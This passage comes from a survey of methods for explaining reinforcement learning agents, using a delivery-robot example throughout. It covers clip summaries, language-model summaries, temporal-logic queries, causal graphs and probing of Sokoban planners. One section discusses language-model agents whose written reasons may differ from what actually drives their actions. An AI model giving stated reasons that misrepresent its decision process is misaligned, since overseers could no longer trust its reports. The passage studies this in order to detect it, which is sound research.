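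The Q-values come from the agent's own network, which can be wrong. Suppose it mistakes the top of the staircase for ordinary floor and estimates 6.2 for driving on. The importance of the staircase falls to 6.2 − 5.9 = 0.3, the lowest of the three, so the summary now shows the doorway and the empty corridor. Since 6.2 is also the highest estimate at the staircase, the robot drives on and falls. The recordings may contain the fall, but the summary leaves it out and shows a robot that waits for people. An engineer could guard against this by also selecting runs that earned far less reward than the network predicted, but only if the accident happened during recording.

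The formula is also sensitive to actions that nobody would consider. If the robot could switch itself off, and doing so had a value of 0 everywhere, a clear corridor one metre from the destination might score 9.9 − 0 = 9.9. That is almost as high as the score for the doorway with a person in it, even though switching off is the only mistake the robot could make in the corridor.

In the original experiments, the algorithm ran the agent 50 times and kept five clips of 40 steps, each ending ten steps after the important state. Whenever it found a state more important than the least important one in the summary, it replaced the least important clip with the new one. This can produce a summary of five nearly identical clips. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and can replace only that one, so a less important scene can stay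 if nothing else resembles it.

Amir and Amir tested the clips with three agents they had trained for different lengths of time to play Ms. Pac-Man. They asked 40 people, and 48 more in a second experiment, which of two agents played better. Clips chosen by importance helped people pick the better agent. But finding a particular flaw is harder than telling a strong player from a weak one, and a summary can help people pick the better agent without showing them the flaw.

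### Adding a local explanation to each clip

A clip shows what the agent does but not which inputs it responds to. Huber and colleagues tried to show these inputs by overlaying saliency maps on clips of agents playing Pac-Man. They compared four kinds of summary, with clips either chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV or drawn at random from the recordings, and with or without saliency maps. Drawing clips at random made common situations more likely to appear.

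Participants compared the performance of two agents, which tested whether they would trust the right one, and described an agent's strategy, which tested their mental model of it. People who saw the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips did better on both tasks than people who saw random clips, and they were more satisfied. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference in most cases, although there was some evidence that the maps helped people recognise what information an agent used.

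The maps had a weakness that may have contributed to this result. Huber and colleagues made them by tracing a Q-value back through the network to the pixels that contributed most. Scrambling the network's weights showed that the maps depended on them, but not enough on those of the last layers, which turn the detected patterns into a separate value for each action. A map for "move left" could therefore look much like a map for "move right". A viewer could see from such a map that the agent responds to a ghost, but not which action the ghost makes it favour.

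Reward decomposition has done better as a local explanation, although the 2022 study of how people judge an agent's preferences found no gain from adding clips to it. Huber and colleagues note that in the strategy-game experiment with saliency maps and reward bars, the bars alone significantly improved people's descriptions of the agent, while the maps alone had only a marginal effect (p = 0.086).

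The tasks favoured different kinds of explanation, so these results don't show that one kind is better in general. Bars for each type of reward show an agent's preferences almost directly, so they have an advantage when the question is about preferences. Clips of critical moments have a similar advantage when people must judge how well an agent plays.

### From trajectories to a written summary

SySLLM uses a large language model to find the pattern in an agent's behavior, which viewers of clips have to find themselves. Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) tested it in *From Actions to Words* on agents in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors and obstacles, and in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft.

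The method starts by running the agent and writing a caption for every step. For the delivery robot, a caption might be "A person is standing in the doorway, two metres ahead. The robot stops." In the experiments, fixed rules produced these captions from the state and the action. A language model is then given the captions, the rewards, the number of each run and a description of the environment, with an instruction to summarise the agent's behaviour concisely. If the captions are too long to process at once, the model summarises them in parts and then summarises the summaries.

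Because the model's output varies, SySLLM generates several candidate summaries. It converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages these lists, and ranks the candidates by their distance from the average. In *SySLLM*, an earlier account of the method, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) generated ten candidates and chose the fifth closest, because they found that the closest summaries tended to be general and the most distant ones full of details.

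This selection favours a typical level of detail but does not check any candidate against the recordings, so an error that all ten share will remain. The summary is also limited to what the captions include, so if they omit the width of the gap, it can't show that the robot stops at narrow gaps. A rare event can be lost when the model condenses part of the recordings, before the final summary is written.

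The summaries often go beyond what the recordings could establish. One describes an agent as consistently avoiding lava, "demonstrating awareness of environmental hazards". The captions can support the claim that the agent avoids lava, but the language model added the part about awareness. The model's prompt also described the task.

Admoni and colleagues check some claims against performance figures, but these are weak tests. One claim is that an agent turns towards the nearest key or door. They check it against the agent's 93% success rate and average run of about 20 steps, but any efficient route would produce similar figures. A direct test would count how often the agent turned towards a more distant key or door.

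### Comparing the summaries with expert accounts

To measure accuracy, Admoni and colleagues recruited six graduate students who had trained such agents. Three of them watched a two-minute video of each agent and wrote their own summary, following the same guidelines as the language model. The researchers then split all the summaries into single claims and scored a full match between two claims as 1, a partial match as 0.5 and no match as 0.

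Recall is the share of an expert's claims that also appear in the SySLLM summary. Precision is the share of SySLLM's claims that the experts support. If seven of a summary's ten claims match fully, two match partially and one doesn't match, its precision is (7 + 2 × 0.5)/10 = 0.8. The 2026 paper reports an average recall of 0.840 and an average precision of 0.839 across eight agents. Recall was below 0.8 for three agents and precision was below 0.8 for two, although the paper describes both as consistently above 0.8. An agent that acted at random in Crafter had the highest precision, 0.929.

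Precision was based only partly on comparing SySLLM's claims with the experts' independent accounts. When an expert had not mentioned a claim, the researchers showed it to the expert and asked whether it was right. This avoids penalising a summary for correct details that the expert had missed, but people may accept a plausible claim that they would never have made themselves. However, all the experts rejected one claim, that an agent frequently checked for walls in its path and on neighbouring tiles.

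The experts could also have missed or misread parts of the policy. They had seen two minutes of video, while the language model had captions from 50 runs of each MiniGrid agent. A summary could therefore lose points for correctly describing a rare behaviour, and it would gain points for a mistake the experts also made. No one measured fidelity by using the summaries to predict the agent's actions.

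### Preference and understanding

Admoni and colleagues also recruited 200 people online, of whom 192 remained in the analysis, to compare SySLLM's text with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos. Each person watched a two-minute video of an agent, rated both kinds of summary, and then chose between them. Most people (75.5%) preferred the text, which also received higher ratings on all eight measures, including clarity, usefulness and accuracy.

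Participants may have preferred the text because it offered an interpretation of the agent's behavior, when they had all just watched the agent for two minutes and another video only showed more of the same. Some gave this reason and praised the text for explaining why the agent acted as it did.

The other task tested whether people could use a summary. They received either the text or the video and had to decide which of three 20-second clips showed the same agent. Both groups did better than chance, and the difference between them was not significant for any of the three agents:

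| Agent to identify | p-value for correct answers | p-value for confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Random | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Short-sighted | 0.39 | 0.0008 |

The results support neither part of the claim in the 2026 paper's introduction that SySLLM performs "equally well or better" on this task. A non-significant difference doesn't prove that two methods are equal, and the direction of the estimated difference varied among the three agents. For the short-sighted agent, people with the text were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

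The 2025 paper quotes a participant who had learned from the text about "strategies and code that the agent is using", such as always turning right at a wall. The short-sighted agent used a neural network with no such code, and the right-hand rule was the language model's description of its movements. The text may have described those movements well, but it gave the participant an untested belief about what caused them.

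### Letting the user ask for clips

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets the user search the recordings, whereas with HIGHLIGHTS and SySLLM the designer decides what people see. An expert first defines predicates like those in CAPS, such as "the car is in lane 1". The system then translates every recorded state into the predicates that are true of it.

Users search for sequences of these predicates. Amitai and colleagues initially let people write requests in their own words, but got requests such as "The Frog can jump longer", which were too vague for a search. In the final version, people choose a start, an end and a constraint on what happens in between from drop-down menus. The system turns their choices into a formula in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how things change over time. With suitable predicates, a query about the delivery robot could be

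occupied ∧ moving ∧ X(moving U past),

where ∧ means "and", X means "from the next step" and U means "until". It finds clips in which the robot approaches an occupied doorway and keeps moving until it is past it. For a robot that is supposed to stop for people, these clips would show failures.

To answer a query, the system reads through a recording until it reaches the end of a stretch that satisfies the formula. It then reads backwards to find where the stretch begins. It reads the recording at most twice, and the search took about 0.2 seconds on average.

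The user can change the level of detail by adding or removing predicates. "The robot gets past the doorway" matches many clips, and adding "a person is there" and "without stopping" narrows them down. Searching for staircases would find the fall that HIGHLIGHTS left out, because the search doesn't use the agent's values. But the user has to think of searching for staircases, and the expert must have provided a predicate for them. In the tests, people wanted to ask about speed and distance but could not, even though the menus allowed 30,000 queries about a car on a highway.

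Amitai and colleagues first checked whether people without training in logic could understand the queries. They asked 40 people to match queries with videos and descriptions, and excluded two who finished suspiciously fast. About 90% of the answers were correct on four of the six questions, where guessing would give 25%. Most errors came from ignoring the constraints or confusing "behind" with "in front of".

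A further study tested whether the queries helped people find a fault. The researchers built a car that drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and from then on tried to crash. Because they had built the fault, they knew its cause, which is rare in research on explanations. Eight graduate students searched for the trigger with ASQ-IT, and five watched HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips.

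Four of the eight ASQ-IT users found the exact trigger, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users. On a scale from 0 to 3, the ASQ-IT group's average rose from 1.0 for initial guesses to 1.9 for final answers, while the HIGHLIGHTS group's fell from 2.0 to 1.4. Some of that fall is due to the scoring, because a person could earn 2 points by including the right trigger among several initial guesses but had to give a single final answer. The scores are only suggestive because the study had 13 participants and one of the researchers sat beside them.

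In their comments, HIGHLIGHTS users complained that the clips showed moments close to a crash and sometimes left out the event that caused it. They also could not search for counterexamples, whereas an ASQ-IT user who suspected that lane 2 was the cause could search for clips in lane 2 without the other car and rule out the lane as the sole cause.

Such a search can partly serve as an experiment, but it covers only combinations that occurred during recording, so it can't replace the test with the coat stand. If the search finds nothing, the agent may never behave this way, or it may just not have been in the situation yet.

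### Running an explanation as a set of rules

A written explanation can also be tested without human readers if it is specific enough for a program to follow, by running the program and observing the results. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, generate explanations in a form that allows this.

A user might ask when an agent that controls a mobile-phone antenna will tilt it upwards. Terra and colleagues' method uses a language model only to translate the question into a database query. The method then replaces each number in the matching states with a level such as "low" or "high", groups similar states, and keeps the most frequent ones in each group. Features with the same level throughout a group form one condition, and a template turns the conditions into a sentence. The researchers also tried using three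 language models to write the sentences, but the models left out some of the information and misstated some of the rest. Those models were small by 2026 standards, so newer ones might do better.

Each condition then becomes a rule for choosing an action. If several actions share a condition, the rules favour the one the agent took most often under it. If a state meets no condition, the program uses the closest one. Terra and colleagues measured the fidelity of these rules on 10,000 recorded steps and then used the rules alone to control the task.

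They also varied the number of levels per feature from two to seven. Averaged over four tasks, fidelity rose from 74.7% with two levels to 80.2% with five, then fell to 79.4% with seven. The explanations grew from about 15 conditions to about 20. Finer levels also reduced contradictions, where the same condition appeared under different actions.

Running the rules revealed differences that fidelity did not. In Mountain Car, moving from five levels to six changed fidelity only from 91.6% to 90.5%, but the reward fell from −68.8 to −81.7 on a scale where −100 means failure. For the antennas, the rules that matched the agent best were not the ones that performed best:

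| Controller | Actions matched | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | – | 0.554 |
| Rules with two levels | 70.4% | 0.544 |
| Rules with six levels | 78.9% | 0.497 |
| Rules with six levels, adjusted for fidelity | 80.2% | 0.505 |

The versions also differ in how they set the boundaries between levels, so the number of levels may not be the only reason. The rules performed poorly in two other tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. Terra and colleagues attribute this to a few wrong actions at critical moments.

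This test is stricter than asking people whether they like an explanation, and it would expose a summary that is fluent but too vague to act on. But the program resolves contradictions and fills gaps with calculations that a reader would not perform, so its success doesn't mean a person could do the same. The rules may also complete the task for different reasons than the agent does.

### When the agent writes its own reasons

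Some agents are themselves language models that write out their reasoning before they act. There is more reason to treat this text as an explanation than to treat an observer's summary as one, because the model can use the text when choosing its action. However, training does not guarantee that the text is accurate. Suppose a robot writes "a person is in the way, so I will wait", but it actually stops because of the narrow gap. If reinforcement learning rewards only the delivery, the robot gets the same reward whether or not its stated reason is true, as long as it takes the same action.

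Research on language models gives reason to expect such mismatches. *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (Admoni, 2026) reviews earlier findings that the features models emphasise in their explanations often differ from those that drive their decisions. Admoni and colleagues (2025) measure this mismatch by estimating how strongly each part of the input influences the model's decision and how strongly it influences the explanation, then comparing the results. If the width of the gap most influenced the robot's decision but the person most influenced its explanation, the two would be poorly aligned.

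In tests across several datasets and model families, this alignment was largely unrelated to accuracy, so a model that usually decides correctly may still explain its decisions badly. Further training on preferred explanations improved the alignment without making the decisions worse.

An explanation can be aligned in this sense and still be untrue. For example, it could depend heavily on the width of the gap yet mention only the person. The tests covered language models' decisions in general, not agents trained with reinforcement learning to act over many steps, so we can't tell from them how often such agents' written reasoning names the wrong cause.

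An engineer can test a particular agent's stated reason with a coat stand, as with any other robot. The engineer can also change the written reasoning to "the way is free", leaving the scene as it is, to see whether the text affects the action. If the robot still stops, its decision did not depend on that sentence. If it drives on, the text influences its action, but the original text may still have left out what made the robot stop.

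Admoni also plans to combine the two kinds of agent by having a trained policy propose several actions and a language model rank them in writing. The text could then show why the model ranked waiting above driving on, but it would not explain why the policy proposed those two actions.

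## Agents and causal models built in layers

A coarse and a fine description of the same policy can contradict each other, especially if they are made separately. Deriving both from one structure may help, but it doesn't guarantee that they agree. A hierarchical agent already has such a structure, and a causal model can provide one for an ordinary agent. In most of these methods, a person still chooses the terms used in the explanation.

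### Agents that choose among skills

In a hierarchical agent, a high-level policy picks a skill, such as "go to the lift", and the skill is itself a policy that picks individual actions. Researchers developed such agents mainly to improve performance on tasks that break down into subtasks. Saulières counts 20 works on hierarchical policies, 12 of which aim at interpretability. Some of these label the levels with symbols or plain language. One, by Rietz and colleagues, adds reward decomposition to explain both the agent's policy and its individual actions.

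*SkillTree* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a hierarchy to make decision trees practical for controlling robot arms. An ordinary tree is poorly suited to continuous movements because it has a limited number of leaves to hold commands, so the leaves in SkillTree hold skills instead.

Training starts from recordings of an arm doing various tasks. The method cuts them into segments of ten time steps, and an encoder network turns each segment into a list of numbers, z. A codebook contains one such list for each skill, e₁ to e_K, and the segment is assigned to the skill with the closest list:

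k = argmin_j ‖z − e_j‖.

A decoder network learns to reproduce the arm's actions from the current state and the skill's list, and becomes the low-level policy. Wen and colleagues used 16 skills in two environments and eight in another.

The high-level policy is a decision tree that picks a new skill every ten steps. During reinforcement learning it is a "soft" tree, in which each node weighs all the features and sends the state left or right with some probability. This lets it be trained like a neural network but makes it hard to read. Wen and colleagues therefore run the trained soft tree 1,000 times and fit an ordinary tree, with one feature per node, to its choices. In the best version, they first discard runs in which the arm completed few subtasks.

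They compared this tree with SPiRL, an agent that chooses skills with a neural network, and with an ordinary tree trained to imitate SPiRL. The first four columns of figures give the average number of subtasks completed, out of four in the kitchen and CALVIN tasks:

| Policy | Kitchen, task 1 | Kitchen, task 2 | CALVIN | Office | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPiRL | 3.08 | 2.82 | 2.80 | 1.48 | – |
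| Neural network with discrete skills | 2.97 | 2.04 | 2.10 | 1.69 | – |
| Ordinary tree imitating SPiRL | 2.11 | 1.16 | 1.02 | 0.00 | 949–998 |
| SkillTree, best version | 3.25 | 2.62 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 64 |

SkillTree did better than SPiRL in three of the four tasks, though the margins in the kitchen and CALVIN were small compared with the variation between runs. A much smaller tree, three levels deep, still completed an average of 3.03 subtasks in the first kitchen task.

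The 64 leaves cover only the choice of skill. A neural network still turns each skill into joint movements, and the tree does not show how. Like an ATA map, the tree describes only the agent built around it and may not match the soft tree or SPiRL.

### When a skill's label is wrong

SkillTree's skills are numbered but not named, so someone has to work out what each one does. Wen and colleagues made the agent use a single skill throughout a run and recorded which subtasks it completed. One skill could complete several subtasks, with varying success. This is possible because the decoder also uses the current state, so the same skill can produce different movements in different places.

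Suppose the engineers of the delivery robot label one skill "go through the doorway" because that is what it usually does. When a person is standing in the doorway, the low-level policy stops the robot while the high-level tree keeps selecting the same skill. The explanation "It chose to go through the doorway because it is carrying a parcel" then correctly describes the tree's choice but is misleading about what the robot does in the next ten steps. If the tree never splits on whether a person is present, no path through it includes the reason the robot stopped.

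Using one skill for a whole run doesn't test such a label properly, because it takes the agent into states where the tree would never choose that skill. A better test would be to record what happens in the ten steps after each time the tree chooses the skill, and to count the outcomes separately for clear and occupied doorways. Wen and colleagues plotted the choices in one successful run, in which the arm often repeated a skill until it had finished a subtask, but we can't tell from a single run when a skill does something else.

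*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Multilevel Subgoal Discovery* (Demin and Ponomaryov, 2022) shows that an agent in grid worlds can also create its own terms. The agent has to pick up numbered items in order. It learns rules with probabilities, such as "if item 3 is on the right and I turn right, item 3 will be in front". It then chains the rules into policies and scores each policy by multiplying the probabilities of its rules.

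Moving onto item 3 works only if the agent already has item 2, but its sensors don't register whether it does. If the agent had item 2 in 40% of the recorded attempts, a policy of turning right and moving forward scores 1 × 0.4 = 0.4. The agent therefore adds a new term, "has item 2", which becomes true once it has picked up that item. A policy that requires this term scores close to 1.

The agent checks one level against another by looking for subgoals that make its policies for the higher goal more successful. Each new term is also defined exactly by the agent's sensor readings, so its meaning doesn't depend on a label that someone adds later. But the agent learns rules in small, discrete worlds, and a deep network has no such list of terms to extend.

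### Reading answers from a causal graph

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* adds a graph of how actions change the world, without changing the agent's policy. In a simplified version of StarCraft II, the agent can build supply depots, build barracks, train marines or attack. The graph's variables include the numbers of depots, barracks, friendly units, and destroyed enemy units and buildings. Each arrow is labeled with an action. For example, when the agent trains marines, its number of units depends on how many depots and barracks it has.

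Someone has to draw the graph by hand, but the method learns the equations from recorded steps. After each step, it updates only the equations for the action the agent took.

To answer "why did the agent build a supply depot?", the method follows the arrows from that action to the rewards. More depots allow more units, and more units destroy more of the enemy. If the chain is long, the answer leaves out the middle and keeps only the variable that the action changes, the variables just before the rewards, and the rewards.

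To answer a "why not" question, such as why the agent didn't build barracks, the method uses its equations to work out when barracks would have been the better choice and compares those conditions with the actual ones. In the worked example, the agent has one depot and would need three for barracks to be the better choice. The resulting explanation is that it built a depot to have more depots, with the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

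The equations model the environment, not the policy. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that answers based on them explain why an action would be a good idea, not why the agent chose it. The delivery robot that responds only to narrow gaps would get the same explanation as one that responds to people, because stopping prevents a collision in both cases.

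Madumal and colleagues tested whether the equations could predict the agent's actions, assuming that it takes the action with the largest predicted effect. With the simplest equations, the predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II but only 56.9% of the time for a two-legged walker, whose continuous actions the method doesn't handle well.

Their study with 120 people also compared two levels of detail. Participants could score up to 16 points for predicting the agent's actions, and answering "I don't know" every time would have earned 8. The average score was 10.9 with the abstract graph, 10.2 with a detailed graph that included the individual actions behind each step, 9.0 with a simpler explanation, and 8.5 with no explanation. Only the abstract graph was significantly better than both the simpler explanation and none. The two graphs did not differ significantly, so the study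 doesn't show that the added detail made predictions worse. Each person saw only one version, so the study also doesn't show whether people could have used both graphs together.

### Naming a later action

Distal explanations add an action that the agent is likely to take later. The idea came from an experiment in which 30 people explained an agent's behaviour in their own words. Their 240 explanations often mentioned a future action that the current one makes possible, such as training soldiers once the agent has built barracks.

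The method imitates the policy with a small decision tree that has as many leaves as actions. A recurrent neural network, which processes sequences, predicts the later action, and a hand-drawn causal graph supplies the goal. If someone asks why the agent trains marines instead of building barracks, the answer might be that it has fewer than the optimal 18 units, that more marines will enable it to attack, and that attacking serves the goal of destroying the enemy.

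The tree predicted actions more accurately than the equations in all six test environments. Its accuracy was 97.4% in StarCraft II and 88.7% in Mountain Car, where the best set of equations reached 69.7%.

An engineer could use the tree and the graph to check each other, but the method keeps a variable from the tree only if it also lies on the graph's causal chain for that action. Suppose the tree shows that the delivery robot stops at gaps narrower than 70 centimetres, but the graph links stopping only to people. The method would discard gap width as causally irrelevant, hiding a mismatch that the engineer needs to know about.

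The later action is also only a forecast. The recurrent network learns which action tends to follow the current one, but not whether the later action depends on it. The method accepts the forecast only if the action lies on the graph's chain, so the claim that one action enables the other comes from whoever drew the graph. To test that claim, one would have to forbid the later action and plan again, as Hüyük and Doshi-Velez do for their link scores.

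In a further study, 90 people answered questions about three scenarios. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 50% or 53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

The published results include both figures for causal explanations in the first scenario. Distal explanations were significantly better than no explanation in every scenario, but significantly better than causal ones only in the building task. In that task, people chose their own next action instead of predicting the agent's, and naming a coming action may have helped more directly with that choice. The two user studies, from 2019 and 2020, both relied on hand-drawn graphs for small scenarios with four or five actions.

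### Learning the graph from recordings

In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) learn the graph's arrows from data. Their main example is MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game on a 16 × 16 grid. Workers gather resources and build barracks, which produce fighters called Light, Heavy and Ranged. Each player controls many units at once, so linking every arrow to a single action would make little sense, and the arrows connect variables directly instead.

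The raw state contains 27 features for each cell of the grid. CausalXRL replaces them with counts that experts consider useful, such as the agent's barracks or the enemy's Heavies. It replays recorded games and stores the counts each time they change. For every pair of counts, Z and Y, it then fits a model *f* that predicts the next change in Y from Z and the other counts, X. The model adds up the predictions of many small regression trees and also estimates its own uncertainty. The effect of Z on Y in a given situation is

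f(Z = 1, X) − f(Z = 0, X).

The counts are standardised, so this compares a count one standard deviation above average with an average count. CausalXRL draws an arrow from Z to Y if at least 97.5% of the estimated effects have the same sign.

The result is a global graph, which covers all the recorded games but doesn't show how strong each arrow is. A local model covers a single moment. It calculates each arrow's strength by putting the current counts into the same fitted trees, so it needs no further training. For example, a user could look up what affects the enemy's Heavies in the global graph, then use the local model to see which influence is strongest now.

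In the local model for one game, the agent's barracks led to more Ranged units, which led to fewer enemy Heavies. The agent then produced a Ranged unit, which destroyed a Heavy. In the model, the agent's own Ranged and Heavy units also reduced each other's numbers, with strengths of −0.88 and −0.55. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in what to produce.

The two levels can still disagree. Suppose more barracks lead to more workers in half of the recorded situations and to fewer in the other half. The global graph then has no arrow between them, because neither sign reaches 97.5%, while the local model may have a strong arrow in every situation. An arrow in the global graph can also be wrong for the few situations where the effect is reversed. Zhang and colleagues suggest grouping similar situations and drawing an arrow if the effect is consistent within any group. This would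 recover some missing arrows, but CausalXRL has no step for detecting conflicts, and it doesn't apply the formal test of making the same change in both descriptions.

The arrows also depend on the threshold. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from a 90% interval to the usual 95%, five arrows disappeared. One led from the enemy's barracks to its Heavies, although only barracks can produce Heavies. At 99%, both arrows between the agent's Heavies and Ranged units disappeared as well. A missing arrow is therefore weak evidence that one thing doesn't influence another.

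To interpret the remaining arrows as causes, Zhang and colleagues assume that the variables include everything that affects both ends of an arrow. They therefore add elapsed game time, since many events happen at similar stages of a game. But unit counts don't include the units' positions, and an army next to the enemy's base could affect both what the agent builds and what the enemy loses. Zhang and colleagues describe the graphs as models of the policy's behaviour, not records of its internal reasoning.

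They also propose a procedure for choosing the variables. Experts first suggest terms independently, then argue about them over the same replays, and finally vote. The score for a term is

Σ cᵢvᵢ / Σ cᵢ,

where vᵢ is 1 if expert *i* accepts the term and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is that expert's confidence. If two experts with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 accept a term and another with 0.5 rejects it, the score is 1.5/2 = 0.75. The engineers then check on new recordings that their program applies the term as the experts meant it. This guards against vague terms, but it can't supply one that no expert thought of.

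### Testing CausalXRL

To measure fidelity, Zhang and colleagues included the agent's action as a variable and predicted it from the variables with arrows leading to it, giving more weight to stronger arrows. They compared the accuracy with that of two simple surrogates:

| Environment | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| LunarLander | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
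| PongDuel | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

The test used only states in which the local model had at least one arrow leading to the action, so it excluded those where the model gave no basis for predicting the action. If the excluded states made up 20% of all states, 86% accuracy on the rest would mean correct predictions in only 69% of all states. The test also doesn't directly validate the graphs of unit counts, because they have no variable for the agent's action.

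Eight experienced strategy game players then tried CausalXRL on MicroRTS. They compared the global graph with causes they had noticed themselves in a recorded game, and answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen next. With the local model, they got eight out of eight answers right. Without it, they got four out of eight, although they could look back at earlier states and see each feature's importance score. One question was which of the agent's unit types would be affected first if the enemy built more Heavies. A graph with arrows from enemy Heavies nearly shows the answer, so this question was partly a test of reading the graph.

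The players rated the local models between 4.4 and 4.6 out of 5 for understanding, satisfaction and sufficient detail. The global graph scored 4.5 for understanding but only 3.75 for sufficient detail. One player said that showing average strengths on the graph could mislead people when effects vary, but that users might still want to know whether an influence is positive or negative. The same player needed help to see that two units reducing each other's numbers was a trade-off and not a contradiction. Zhang and colleagues present the study as exploratory because of its size.

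### Starting with the intention

The order in which people receive the levels may also matter. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2020), in *Are We On The Same Page?*, tested explanations that start with the robot's intention and add detail only where the person needs it. In their scenario, an earthquake has damaged an office building, and a robot guides a trapped person out. The robot might begin by saying that the power is out. If that isn't enough, it can add that a door has locked and the lift no longer works. The robot learns from expert examples which explanations to give, but the routes come from a symbolic planner, not a deep network.

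Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama analysed 54 responses across ten variants of the scenario. They compared their method with one that spreads explanations over the course of the plan and another that gives all the details in a preferred order. People also had to spot questionable actions, since the experimenters had inserted three random ones among 36:

| Explanations | Accuracy | Actions people questioned | Average number of explanations |
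|---|---|---|---|
| Intention first | 94.4% | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Spread over the plan | 86.6% | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| All details in order | 77.5% | 7.2 | 9.0 |

People also rated mental demand and time pressure lowest when the intention came first, and Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama report statistically significant differences between the methods. But the people who got the intention first received fewer than half as many explanations as the others, which alone could have reduced their workload. To separate the two effects, a study would need to give everyone the same number of explanations.

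People who stop at the first satisfactory level may also never see a detail that contradicts it. That mattered little here, because the researchers had defined both levels and the links between them. But if a learned skill were labelled "go through the doorway", few people would ask for more, because the label sounds reasonable. Someone would have to check the lower level from time to time, even when the higher-level explanation seems good enough.

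## From behaviour to the computation inside the network

An engineer can check a label such as "go through the doorway" by watching what the robot does next, but watching helps less with a claim such as "it plans a route". A robot that turns left at a junction, towards the lift, may have worked out a route, or training may have left it with a habit of turning left there whenever it carries a parcel for another floor. Planning and habit produce the same behaviour on ordinary trips, so researchers look for the difference in the network's activations, the numbers its units produce in response to the current state.

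### Reading a concept and changing it

A probe is a simple model that reads a concept from activations. Researchers run the agent, record its activations *g* at each step together with what it did later, and fit a list of weights w_k for each possible answer *k*. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds the results to get a score,

s_k = w_k · g,

and gives the answer with the highest score. With invented numbers, suppose the robot's network has two activations, g = (2, 1), and the probe's weights are (1, 0) for "left" and (0, 1) for "right". The scores are 2 and 1, so the probe predicts a left turn.

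If the probe is usually right, the activations contain information about the next turn that a weighted sum can extract. But the rest of the network may not use that information. The probe may also work out the turn partly by itself, for example from a copy of the parcel's destination. To check for this, researchers train another probe on the raw input and compare the two.

An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers change the activations, let the network finish its calculation and watch what the agent does. For example, adding twice the probe's weights for "right" to the activations (2, 1) gives (2, 3), so the probe now predicts a right turn. If the robot also turns right, these activations influence its turns. Causal abstraction uses the same kind of test.

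Interventions can also mislead. A large change may produce activations that never occur in normal operation, and the disrupted robot might turn right by accident, so researchers also try random changes of the same size for comparison. If the robot still turns left after the intervention, the network may hold another copy of the information elsewhere, much as the robot with two person detectors still stopped when one was blanked out.

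### Looking for plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets between walls. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned the game from rewards alone, without a built-in model of how moves change the board. Its network has three layers with a memory that lasts from one step to the next. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. The network runs its calculation three times before each move, and researchers call each run a tick.

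Earlier work had found that such agents solve more levels when they get extra time before their first move. Planning could explain this, but so could complicated habits. Bush and colleagues require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

They probed two concepts for each square: whether and from which direction the agent would step onto it again, and whether and in which direction the agent would push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. Each probe used only the 32 activations at one square, yet far outperformed a probe that used the square's raw contents. Adding the neighbouring squares' activations helped little, so the network stores its information about a square at that square's position.

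The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In the published examples, paths grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the plans matched its later behaviour better with each tick, on average over 1,000 games.

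To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long route, either for the agent to walk or for a box to travel. They made 25 levels of each type and rotated and reflected them to get 200. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers added the probe's weights for "never" along that route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route:

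| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe's weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe's weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights worked about 30% of the time in most cases, but success varied widely between random sets. Some successes may therefore come from disturbing the short route, without conveying any direction. The results for boxes in the third layer are hardest to explain this way, because random weights almost never worked there.

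The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans consists mainly of examples, so it is weaker than the evidence that the agent acts on them. The plans also became readable at about the same point in training as extra time began to help the agent, as one would expect if it used that time to plan.

### Probes that predict well and change little

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a similar agent and tested it on difficult standard levels instead of handmade ones. They measured how well each probe predicted the future with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. They then measured how often changing the activations changed the agent's behaviour as intended. The "best case" counts an attempt as successful if any of the alternative directions or choices worked:

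| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Effect on average | Effect in the best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
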